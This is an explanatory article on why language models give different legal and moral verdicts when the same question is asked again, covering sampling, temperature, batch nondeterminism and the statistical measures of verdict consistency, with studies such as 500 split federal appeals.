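# How much language models' moral and legal verdicts change when the same question is asked again

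## How a language model reaches a verdict, and why it can reach two

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When given the facts of a lawsuit or a moral dilemma and asked who is in the right, it usually writes some analysis and takes one side, which is its verdict. If asked exactly the same question again, it may return the opposite verdict, even if the user has turned off the obvious source of randomness.

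One example is a dispute over a Colorado statute that denied certain criminal justice records to anyone who wanted them for direct solicitation. Two law partners and the director of a recovery programme had used the records to mail advertising to people facing traffic and alcohol charges. They lost access after refusing to sign a statement promising not to use the records for solicitation, and they sued, arguing that the statute violated their right to free speech. Those defending the statute replied that the Constitution does not require a government to release its data for commercial use, and that people who have been charged but not convicted have a claim to privacy.

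In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) distilled this dispute from a 1994 federal appeals case on which the judges had split. They sent the same 619-word question 20 times to each of three leading models of the day. OpenAI's GPT-4o sided with one party 12 times and with the other 8 times. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 split 11 to 9, and Google's Gemini 1.5 split 10 to 10. The question is an extreme case, printed because all three models wavered on it. A legal expert read pairs of opposed answers to questions from the same collection and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers weighed the same interests differently. In the Colorado dispute, much depended on whether the restriction was "no more extensive than is necessary to serve the state interest", a test loose enough that a competent lawyer could argue it either way. Some answers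 upheld the statute because they found that the restriction met this test, while the others found that it did not.

So a blunder in one of the two runs does not explain the reversal. The explanation lies in how a model produces text.

### From prompt to verdict

Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for programmers, gives the example of "ChatGPT is great!", which is six tokens. From the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token that could come next and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step programmers call sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. An answer of several hundred words takes at least several hundred draws.

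Each new token joins the text from which the model predicts all later ones, so a verdict depends on what the model wrote before it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's prompt told the models to think step by step, so they wrote their analysis first, and it became part of the text from which they predicted the verdict. Many recent models write out such reasoning without being told to. Anthropic turned it on by default in its Claude Opus 5 model, but the reply omits the reasoning text by default, so a reader may never see the passage that decided the verdict.

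Long answers with headings and sub-headings do not always end in a clear decision. So after each answer, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme sent a second request asking which of the two parties should prevail, and recorded that reply.

An invented case shows how much one early word can affect a model's answer. A florist orders 200 vases for a wedding. The order form reads "delivery around 1 June", but the florist had mentioned on the phone that the wedding was on 2 June. The vases arrive on 3 June and the florist refuses to pay. Suppose a model's answer begins "This case turns on what the two sides", and the model assigns a 55% probability to "wrote" as the next word and 45% to "knew".

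If the model draws "wrote" (probability 0.55), the analysis naturally continues with the order form. "Around 1 June" easily covers a delay of two days, so the wholesaler wins in, say, 90% of those runs. If the model draws "knew" (probability 0.45), the analysis naturally continues with the phone call. The wholesaler knew about the wedding, and vases that arrive after it are useless, so the florist wins in, say, 85% of those runs. Over many runs the wholesaler wins 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.15, or about 56% of the time. Neither analysis contains a mistake. They start from different facts, and the model is almost as likely to start from one as from the other.

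### Temperature and seed

Two settings bear on the draw. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable next word. If $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature widens the differences between scores and a high one narrows them. If "wrote" leads "knew" by 55 to 45 at temperature 1, it leads by about 60 to 40 at 0.5 and by about 73 to 27 at 0.2. The formula doesn't work at exactly 0, so the software takes the most probable token each time. In the florist's case the model would then always write "wrote", and the wholesaler would presumably always win. Repeated runs would no longer show the florist's 44%, even though the case is no clearer than before.

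A computer's random draws come from a formula with a starting value, called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence of draws, so in principle anyone can repeat a run. But OpenAI's guide describes outputs with a fixed seed as only "(mostly) deterministic", and a companion page calls the seed a best effort without a guarantee. Microsoft, which sells access to the same family of models, tells users to expect some variation even with a fixed seed, and more when they allow longer outputs. This makes sense because a longer text has more places where two runs can diverge.

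Setting a seed may not make the output repeatable, because the seed fixes the random draw but not the probabilities. Suppose the draw is 0.5498. If "wrote" has a probability of 0.550, the draw selects "wrote". If the same calculation gives 0.549 on another run, the same draw selects "knew".

Users of the newest commercial models often have neither control, so most leading models in late 2026 run with sampling on. Google ignores the temperature setting from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward and plans to reject it in later generations. Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets temperature to anything other than its default. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested fourteen commercial deployments, each consisting of one model reached through one provider's interface. Eight rejected temperature 0, and four accepted the setting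 but ignored it. The two that ran at 0 were both Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, reached through different interfaces.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee one answer

The 12-to-8 split in the Colorado case came from a model run at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs at temperature 0, whether a request goes to Anthropic directly or through another company's cloud. If the software always picks the most probable token, the probabilities must change from one run to the next.

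A model's probabilities can change between runs because computers round numbers. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round the result back to 1,000, and adding a second 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would then add 8 to 1,000 and round 1,008 to 1,010. Real machines keep more digits and make smaller errors, but a language model performs an enormous number of these sums for every token.

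The order of the arithmetic can change between two identical requests, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, calls a common explanation for this incomplete. That explanation is that the many processing cores of a graphics chip work side by side and may finish in an unpredictable order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the cause in roughly these terms, and the Thinking Machines article quotes its wording. The article points out that multiplying the same two tables of numbers a thousand times on the same chip gives results that agree to the last digit. The operations that a model uses to produce text behave in the same way, so the server returns exactly the same outputs when given exactly the same set of requests.

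To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the set of requests in that batch differs each time. The software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches, so the number of other people using the service at that moment affects the order in which numbers are added within each request. This changes only the rounding, and no content passes between users.

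A shift this small usually has no effect, because the leading token leads by a wide margin, but it can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two texts differed from that word on. They ran four small open models at temperature 0 under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one model that reasons at length, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for the two models that do not. Near-ties were common in the reasoning models, and a long chain of reasoning leaves more text in which an early difference can grow. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the runs with 32-bit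 instead of 16-bit numbers, nearly all of the variation disappeared.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect of batching by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The difference is harmless in a biography because both are true, but if a legal analysis starts with what the parties wrote in one run and what they knew in another, the verdicts could differ.

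The fix was to rewrite the few operations that involve long sums so that they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the rewritten operations, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a test load that took 26 seconds on the standard software took 55, or 42 after some tuning. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that SGLang, a widely used program for running models, had adopted the approach.

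Unlike those two experiments, Suzuki's asked for a judgment. Models had to decide whether public documents about blood glucose meters met a given requirement, using one of three labels: satisfied, not satisfied, or cannot determine. On Suzuki's own server, with eight programs sending requests at once, the open model Gemma 4 31B returned byte-identical answers to all 70 prompts with the batching fix switched on. With the fix off and everything else unchanged, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on 5. This is strong evidence that other people's traffic can change a verdict. The run took 18% longer with the fix. When Suzuki moved the same software to a different type of chip, however, 30 of 650 labels changed even though the prompts were identical.

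### How often identical requests disagree

Commercial services rarely tell customers how they process requests, so outsiders can only send the same request repeatedly and count how often the answer changes. Suzuki ran each prompt ten times, five on each of two days, and twelve of the fourteen deployments changed at least one label. Within a single day, the number of prompts with a changed label ranged from 0 to 18 out of 70. One requirement was that a study include at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. In five runs on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 answered once that the documents met this requirement, once that they did not, and three times that it could not tell. In the two opposed answers, the model cited different studies from the same document, much as the two analyses of the florist's case start from different facts.

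A study of AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over several steps, found higher rates. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) scored each of 400 test cases yes or no according to what the agent did. Between two identical runs through commercial interfaces, the score changed on 13.8% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. No scores changed for seven open models that they ran on their own servers.

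These are not legal or moral verdicts, so the percentages should not be applied to courts. They do not carry over between tasks either. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed no label within a day on Suzuki's 70 prompts, although one or two labels differed the next day, and neither Gemini model changed any outcome on a second, smaller set of 35 agent cases. A plausible reason for the gap is that an agent's task links several model outputs, which gives the results more chances to diverge, but nobody has tested that here. The figures do show that current models still give different answers to identical input, at rates that depend heavily on what they are deciding.

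Evidence is mixed on whether written reasoning makes verdicts change. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports sending 50 comparison questions twice to each of five models built to return a choice with a probability, without writing out their reasoning first. Four repeated every choice and the fifth repeated 96% of them, while the underlying probabilities shifted by 1 to 4 percentage points on average. A shift of that size changes a choice only when the two options are nearly level. But when Suzuki turned reasoning down to the lowest available level in eight deployments, label changes became more frequent in seven of them. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, they rose from 14 prompts to 42 out of 70. Perhaps reasoning amplifies some small differences, as in the florist example, and evens out others.

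### The verdict distribution, variation and bias

If a model can return either verdict, a single verdict doesn't fully describe its response to a prompt. A fuller description is the verdict distribution, which is the share of each possible verdict over many resamples. To resample is to put exactly the same prompt to the same model again and record the new verdict. GPT-4o's observed distribution in the Colorado dispute was 60% for one side and 40% for the other. A person who asks once sees only one verdict and learns little about the distribution. Suzuki calculated that even after five identical answers, the chance that any given run comes out differently could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

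Variation in this sense differs from systematic bias, which is a lean in one direction that persists however often the question is asked. A model that found for the wholesaler in 100 runs out of 100 would show no variation, but it would be badly biased if it also found for the seller in every other sales dispute, whatever the facts. Rerunning the florist's case would never reveal that bias. A model that split 50 to 50 on every dispute would favour neither sellers nor buyers, but its verdict in any one run would be random. Taking the majority of many runs fixes neither problem, because the biased model gives the same answer every time and the evenly split model's majority verdict is still random.

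The two can also occur together. Żatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, asked six commercial systems for six random numbers between 1 and 49, 200 times each. The answers varied from call to call, but not as fair draws would. Each system's most common set made up between 22.5% and 68% of its answers, whereas the chance of any set appearing twice in 200 fair draws is about one in 700.

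Żatuchin's data also separate the effects of the random draw, the wording and the choice of model, each of which can change an answer while the substance of the question stays the same. Rounding differences count as part of the random draw here, because a user who resends a prompt cannot tell the two apart. Under the plainest request, Grok 4.5 returned 36 different sets of lottery numbers in 50 calls. With the wording "pick six lottery numbers", it returned one set 72% of the time, up from 8%. The choice of model also made a difference, since GPT-5.6 Luna returned its most common set in 96% of calls under the same plainest request.

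The same three sources affect verdicts, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose someone rewords the florist's case, asks again, and gets the opposite answer. The new wording may have changed the verdict, or the model may have drawn "knew" by chance this time. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how often the verdict changes when the prompt stays the same.

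## Measuring how much verdicts change

Researchers have several measures of how much verdicts change, and the same verdicts can look steady on one measure and erratic on another.

### Measures for one repeated prompt

Suppose a model decides the florist's case 20 times and finds for the wholesaler in 14 runs and for the florist in 6. The simplest summary is stability, the share of runs that return the most common verdict. If $n_k$ of $n$ runs return verdict $k$, then

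$$\text{stability} = \frac{\max_k n_k}{n}$$

One measure is the share of repeated runs that give the most common verdict. If 14 of 20 runs give the same verdict, the share is 0.70. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used this measure for their legal questions. With two possible verdicts, it can't fall below 0.50.

Stability doesn't show which party usually wins, or whether that party should win. It is also imprecise when there are few runs. The invented model in the florist's case found for the wholesaler about 56% of the time in the long run, but about 15% of 20-run tests would give the wholesaler 14 wins or more. Having few runs also makes stability look too high. A model that decided by tossing a fair coin would have a long-run stability of 0.5, but its measured stability over three runs would average 0.75, because at least two of the three verdicts would always match.

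Pairwise agreement doesn't have this upward bias. It is the share of all pairs of runs that return the same verdict. With $n_1$ verdicts for one party and $n_2$ for the other,

$$\text{pairwise agreement} = 1 - \frac{2\,n_1 n_2}{n(n-1)}$$

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of runs that give the same verdict. If 14 of 20 runs give one verdict and 6 give the other, 14 × 6 = 84 of the 190 pairs disagree, so pairwise agreement is 1 − 84/190, or 0.56. This estimates the chance that two people who submit the same prompt get the same verdict. A model that chose between the two verdicts by tossing a fair coin would average 0.50, regardless of the number of runs.

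Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, introduced the same formula under the name self-consistency. They were studying classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as "will reoffend" and "will not reoffend". In one demonstration they trained 100 simple classifiers, each on a different random sample of the same criminal records. All 100 made the same prediction about one person, but they split evenly over another. Someone who had trained only one classifier, as is usual, would have seen a definite prediction for each person and no sign that other classifiers would disagree about the second.

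Cooper and colleagues derived self-consistency from statistical variance, which they defined as the average disagreement between two classifiers trained in the same way, weighted by how serious each kind of mistake is. Anyone could increase that quantity by choosing larger weights, so they removed the weights and subtracted the remaining rate of disagreement from 1. When they applied the measure to a more complex type of classifier on the same records, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, so the prediction was effectively random.

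Researchers now also use the term "self-consistency" for repeated runs of a single language model, but this is a different experiment. Cooper and colleagues changed the training data, while rerunning a language model changes only the random draw. A language model could return the same verdict every time even though a second model, trained in the same way on slightly different text, would return the opposite one. High self-consistency also doesn't imply accuracy. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) connects this kind of variation to arbitrariness in the legal sense, which a later section covers.

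Some studies allow more than two verdicts. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave models posts from an online forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict. To measure how widely the answers spread over these five options, they ran a sample of the posts 15 times each and calculated normalized entropy:

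$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

$K$ is the number of possible verdicts and $p_k$ is the share of runs that returned verdict $k$. Normalized entropy is 0 if every run agrees and 1 if the runs spread evenly over all possible verdicts. The 14-to-6 split has a normalized entropy of 0.88 if only two verdicts are possible, but 0.38 if five are possible and three never occur. Entropies from studies with different numbers of possible verdicts are therefore not comparable.

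The strictest measure counts a case as unstable if any run dissents. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme applied it in their 500-case test, with 20 runs per case. Its weakness is that the result depends on the number of runs. If a model finds for one party with probability $p$, the chance of seeing at least one dissent in $n$ runs is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If a model favours one party 95% of the time, about 14% of 3-run tests and 64% of 20-run tests will include at least one dissenting verdict, even though the model is the same in both. This measure also puts a single dissent in 20 runs in the same category as an even split, as the table shows.

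| Split over 20 runs | Stability | Pairwise agreement | Entropy, 2 possible verdicts | Entropy, 5 possible verdicts | Any dissent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | No |
| 19 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 14 to 6 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.38 | Yes |
| 10 to 10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.43 | Yes |

### Dividing the variation between sampling and wording

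Suppose someone describes the same facts of the florist's case in three ways and puts each version to the model many times. The wholesaler wins 90% of the runs with one wording, 60% with another and 30% with the last. Some of the variation in verdicts comes from sampling, because each wording produces both results, and the rest comes from the differences in wording.

A standard result called the law of total variance separates the two. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used it to separate the variation between a model's answers to one question from the variation between questions. It works equally well with wordings in place of questions. Score each verdict $Y$ as 1 if the wholesaler wins and 0 if the florist wins, and let $p_w$ be the wholesaler's rate under wording $w$. Then

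$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{mean of } p_w(1-p_w)}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } p_w}_{\text{wording}}$$

The sampling part of the variance is the average of 0.9 × 0.1, 0.6 × 0.4 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.18. The three rates average 0.6, and their squared distances from that average are 0.09, 0 and 0.09, so the wording part is the average of those, 0.06. The two parts add up to the variance of all the runs together, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and wording accounts for a quarter of it.

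Doubling a variance of this kind gives the chance that two runs disagree, which is easier to interpret. If one of these wordings is picked at random and two people both use it, they get opposite verdicts 36% of the time. If each person picks a wording at random independently, they get opposite verdicts 48% of the time.

Dividing the variance this way requires running each wording more than once. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered standard test questions with typos, extra spaces and paraphrases, and found that these changes accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a model answered correctly. But they ran each version only once, so they describe their figure as an upper bound that may include sampling variation. Running many versions of the florist's case like these three once each would still give a variance of about 0.24, but it would not show that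 only 0.06 came from the wording.

The error from not repeating prompts can be large. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 34% of the variance in the quantity of output to repeated sampling and only 4% to the prompt. For originality, the prompt accounted for 36% and sampling for 11%. A study without repeats could not have shown which source of variance was larger in either case.

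Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve the problem, because it can inflate the measured effect of wording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes a design that runs one wording with ten seeds to measure sampling, and 30 wordings at temperature 0 to measure the effect of the prompt. Suppose that at temperature 0 the model always gave each wording of the florist's case the verdict it usually gives that wording. The wholesaler would win every time under two wordings and lose every time under the third. The sampling part would be zero and the wording part would be 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.22, nearly four times its value when the model samples normally.

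Researchers can also make the division with entropy. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), an early example for moral choices, compares the entropy of a model's choices under one fixed form of a question with the entropy when the form is picked at random. For the three versions of the florist's case, entropy averages 0.77 within a wording and is 0.97 when the wording is picked at random, so wording adds 0.20. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the highest rate minus the lowest, which would be 0.6 for the florist's case.

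*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) considers further sources of variation, such as the choice of model and the particular cases in the test. In one application, three models rated whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. The choice of rating model accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and repeated runs accounted for less than 0.5%. Repeated runs contributed so little because chance differences cancel out over many responses, but Messing found that these differences were large for any single response. A developer who wants a model's average score may therefore need few repeats, but this averaging doesn't make the verdict on one person's dispute more reliable.

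### Flip rates and the noise floor

Many studies don't estimate full verdict distributions. They ask once, change the prompt, ask again, and report the flip rate, which is the share of cases whose verdict changed:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of cases with a different verdict after the change}}{\text{number of cases}}$$

The flip rate is hard to interpret by itself because a model's verdict can vary between runs even when the wording stays the same. If a model finds for a party with probability $p$ before the change and $q$ after it, one run of each version will disagree with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. If $p = q = 0.6$ for every case in a study, the rewording has no effect, but the flip rate will still be about 48%.

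The missing comparison is the noise floor, the rate at which verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated. In this example it is also 48%, so the rewording did not raise the rate. In a real study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva made small edits to forum posts, such as changing the weather, and 7.5% of verdicts changed. Verdicts also changed on 4 to 13% of unedited posts when the models were asked again, so most of the 7.5% may have had nothing to do with the edits.

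The noise floor must be measured with the same kind of comparison as the flip rate. If a model favours one of two verdicts 95% of the time, two single runs disagree 9.5% of the time, three runs fail to be unanimous 14% of the time, and a single run differs from the majority of three earlier runs 5.7% of the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured flips against the most common of three original verdicts, but their noise floor of 4 to 13% appears to come from checking whether all three runs agreed. If so, that floor is too high to compare with their flip rate, and the small edits may have had slightly more effect than the comparison suggests.

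*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 language models on grading text, a job developers often give them. The 880 items were split among four tasks: judging whether a statement was true, rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, picking the passage that better answered a query, and picking the better of two chatbot responses. Each model graded each item four times, twice with one wording of the instructions and twice with another, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Repeating each wording made it possible to measure the noise floor, which is how much verdicts change even when the instructions stay the same.

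Their Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items on which two answers match. They calculated it across the two wordings and across exact repeats, then subtracted:

$$\Delta\text{JSS} = \text{JSS}_{\text{across wordings}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{repeats}}$$

This equals the noise floor minus the flip rate, so a negative value means that rewording changes more verdicts than repetition does.

Subtracting the exact-repeat rate can change which model appears more sensitive to wording. On the coherence task, rewording changed 33% of ratings by Llama 3 8B and 38% of those by DeepSeek V4 Flash. Repeating the exact question changed none of Llama's ratings but 33% of DeepSeek's, although both models ran at temperature 0. Rewording therefore reduced agreement by 33 percentage points for Llama and about 5 for DeepSeek's model, and the confidence interval for DeepSeek's reduction includes zero.

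Rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18 points on coherence, 6 on factual accuracy, 5 on choosing between responses and 3 on choosing between passages. Bellibatlu and colleagues did not count models from the same company as independent evidence, because such models tend to share training data and methods. With that adjustment, only the drops on coherence and accuracy were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful. When they reduced the five-point coherence scale to "high" and "low", the drop on coherence shrank from 18 points to 7. A verdict can change in more ways when there are more labels, so a flip rate for five kinds of blame is not comparable with one for two parties to a lawsuit. Using only two labels can also hide a change, such as a move from a confident yes to a hesitant one.

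Subtracting the noise floor from the flip rate can make a change that matters to the people in a dispute look small. With two possible verdicts, the remaining difference is on average $(p-q)^2$, where $p$ and $q$ are the chances of a given verdict under the two wordings. This is a special case of a formula that Bellibatlu and colleagues give. Suppose a rewording lowers the wholesaler's chance of winning from 90% to 60%. The flip rate would be 42% and the average noise floor 33%, so a 30-point fall would leave a difference of only 9 points. A 10-point fall would leave a difference of 1 point.

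When a model's verdicts are very noisy, the noise can hide part of the effect of rewording. If a model splits evenly between two verdicts, a rewording can shift its rate by at most 50 points, which limits the measured difference to 25. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore did not interpret results where a model agreed with itself on fewer than 90% of repeats, which excluded 11 of 98 combinations of model and task. They also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program that sent it items in batches of fifty. Its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured effect of rewording fell from 21 points to 12. The effect looked smaller because the extra noise hid part of it, not because the model had become more robust to wording.

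Even a correct noise floor doesn't show whether two prompts ask the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their test partly because one prompt asked whether a text contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant elsewhere. A model that correctly answered both that prompt and another appeared to have changed its verdict. In the new version, an automated check confirms that paired prompts use the same labels in the same direction, but no independent person has confirmed that the prompts in each pair mean the same thing.

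Studies also need a rule for counting refusals. One Claude Sonnet model declined to answer about a quarter of the passage comparisons, which came from a medical collection. If a refusal counted as a verdict, a model that refused everything would appear perfectly stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues leave refusals out and report them separately. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* likewise treats sampling variation as undefined, not zero, when a model gives fewer than two valid answers.

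### Correcting for agreement by chance

Two sets of verdicts can agree often simply because the model nearly always decides the same way. Suppose a model decides 100 sales disputes under two different wordings and finds for the seller 90 times under each. Even if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, they would match in about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the disputes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

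$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two sets of verdicts matched in 85 of the 100 disputes, and 82 matches were expected by chance, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the format in which they asked for a verdict, 67.6% of verdicts agreed and kappa was 0.55. Those two figures imply that about 28% would have agreed by chance.

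Kappa can make verdicts look less consistent than they are. For the sales verdicts it was 0.17, although only 15 of the 100 changed. Kappa also describes a set of cases, so it isn't useful for a single case such as the florist's dispute. Readers therefore need the raw agreement too, which is why Bellibatlu and colleagues report both. For the coherence ratings, they use a weighted kappa, which counts ratings that differ slightly as partial agreement. Gemma 4 31B gave the same rating under both wordings on 85% of summaries, but its weighted kappa was 0.94 because most of the changes were small.

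### Changes that come from reading the answer

A verdict can also appear to change because of how researchers score the model's answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the sensitivity to wording that earlier studies reported. They gave seven models questions from six standard tests, using 12 wordings of the instructions for each test. Some common scoring methods ignore the written answer and compare only the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. Others search the reply for an answer in a fixed format. Either method can mark a correct answer wrong if a new wording leads the model to express it differently.

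On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When Hua and colleagues had another language model read the replies and decide whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to about half a point. Human readers largely agreed with that model's decisions.

This objection is weak when a model must choose between two named parties. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's follow-up question left little room for misreading. Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that the problem can't arise with their few, fixed labels, but that is slightly too strong because they count an unreadable answer as a disagreement. Unreadable answers were rare for most models, but they made up 22% of one Claude Sonnet model's replies on the passage task, a result that the rule for noisy models excluded.

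Accuracy can also stay steady while verdicts change, because changes from right to wrong can cancel out changes from wrong to right. In the sample that human readers checked, only 73% of questions were consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 wordings. For a set of very hard science questions, it was 52%. As with counting any dissent, a single dissenting result is enough to make a question count as inconsistent. If all questions were equally uncertain, a 2.6% chance of a dissenting result under each wording would produce the 73%. Hua and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0 and did not measure how often results change when the same wording is repeated, so some of the changes may not come from wording.

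The objection matters more when a model answers in free text and a person or another model has to turn the answer into a verdict. In one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's conditions, models responded to the forum posts with ordinary advice, and GPT-4.1-mini sorted each response into one of the five verdicts. When two people sorted a sample of 100 responses, they agreed on 66% of them. They agreed on 89% when they only had to decide whether the response blamed the narrator. Some of the apparent changes between free advice and a forced choice may therefore come from the sorting, especially where the difference is between blaming the narrator and blaming everyone.

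## Court cases put to the same model many times

The Colorado dispute was one of 500 that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme put to three models to count how often a model changes its answer about who should win. Their study appears to be the most direct test of legal verdicts so far, but the way they built the questions limits how far the counts apply to other disputes.

### Five hundred split appeals

All 500 questions come from the federal Courts of Appeals, the level below the US Supreme Court, where three judges usually hear each case. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used only decisions in which one judge dissented, because such cases tend to raise a hard question and produce two well-written opinions with opposite answers. They dropped very short decisions, which often depend on simple procedural matters, and very long ones, which are hard to summarise. They also dropped lawsuits based on state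 law, which can vary by state.

OpenAI's o1 model then condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It was instructed to present both sides with equal strength, give no hint of the outcome and change the names, since the published opinions were almost certainly in the tested models' training data. The finished questions averaged 665 words. Each model answered each question 20 times at temperature 0, giving 10,000 answers per model.

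A question counted as unstable if even one of its 20 verdicts differed from the rest.

| Model | Unstable questions | Chance that two single runs disagree | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 (10.6%) | 1–6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 (43.0%) | 4–23% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 (50.4%) | 5–27% | 46.4% |

The third column, calculated from the counts in the second, gives the chance that two people who each ask once get opposite verdicts, averaged over all 500 questions. The low figure assumes that every unstable question split 19 to 1, and the high figure assumes that every one split 10 to 10. GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of questions just short of unanimity, so their true figures should be well below the high one. GPT-4o's 43% share of unstable questions therefore overstates the risk that a second run would contradict the first.

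The models were mostly unstable on different questions. At least one model was unstable on 340 of the 500, but all three were unstable on only 24. If the models' instability had been unrelated, all three would have been unstable on about 12. The correlations between the models' stability scores were weak, from 0.12 to 0.18, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme conclude that most instability is specific to the model. But their counts also suggest that some questions are hard for more than one model. Claude, the most stable of the three, was unstable on 53 questions, and GPT-4o or Gemini was also unstable on 47 of them, compared with about 35 expected by chance.

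Neither the subject nor the length of a question explains much of the instability. Of the 24 questions on which every model was unstable, ten were criminal matters, which is consistent with these courts' heavy criminal caseload, and the rest came from many areas of law. Longer questions made Gemini slightly less stable and had no detectable effect on the other two models.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme ran a smaller test on o1, whose temperature OpenAI had fixed at 1. They chose 50 questions from across the range of GPT-4o's stability, and o1's answer changed between runs on 14 of them, or 28%, with a margin of error of 12 points. If the two models were equally unstable, the chance of seeing a gap this large would be 4%. The paper describes this figure as the probability that the models are equally unstable, but it matches the result of a standard significance test. o1 was probably more stable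 than GPT-4o, which ran at temperature 0, so temperature is a poor guide to which of two models is more stable. One explanation they offer is that o1's longer reasoning makes its answers more consistent, which would fit Suzuki's later finding that labels usually changed more often when models reasoned less.

### Agreement with the courts and between models

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme expected a good model to side with the actual winner slightly more than half the time, because the winner's arguments were probably a little stronger and the ruling shifted the law in favour of similar parties. They report that GPT-4o and Claude did slightly better than chance and Gemini slightly worse, each with a margin of error of about 1 percentage point.

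That margin is too narrow because it assumes the 10,000 answers are independent, when the 20 answers to each question largely repeat each other. Treating the 500 questions as the sample gives a margin closer to 4 points, and none of the three results is then clearly different from chance.

The models agreed with each other far more than with the courts. GPT-4o and Claude gave the same verdict 79% of the time, and the other two pairs did so 70 to 72% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that o1's summaries may have made some questions favour one side, or that similar training led the models to similar answers.

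The verdict also depends on which model a person asks. Two people who both used Claude would have received opposite verdicts at most 6% of the time, compared with 30% if one had used Gemini instead. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, calls the choice of model "an exercise of legal judgment". Rizner works for Filevine, a legal software company, but the appeals data support the point.

### Hard cases and balanced summaries

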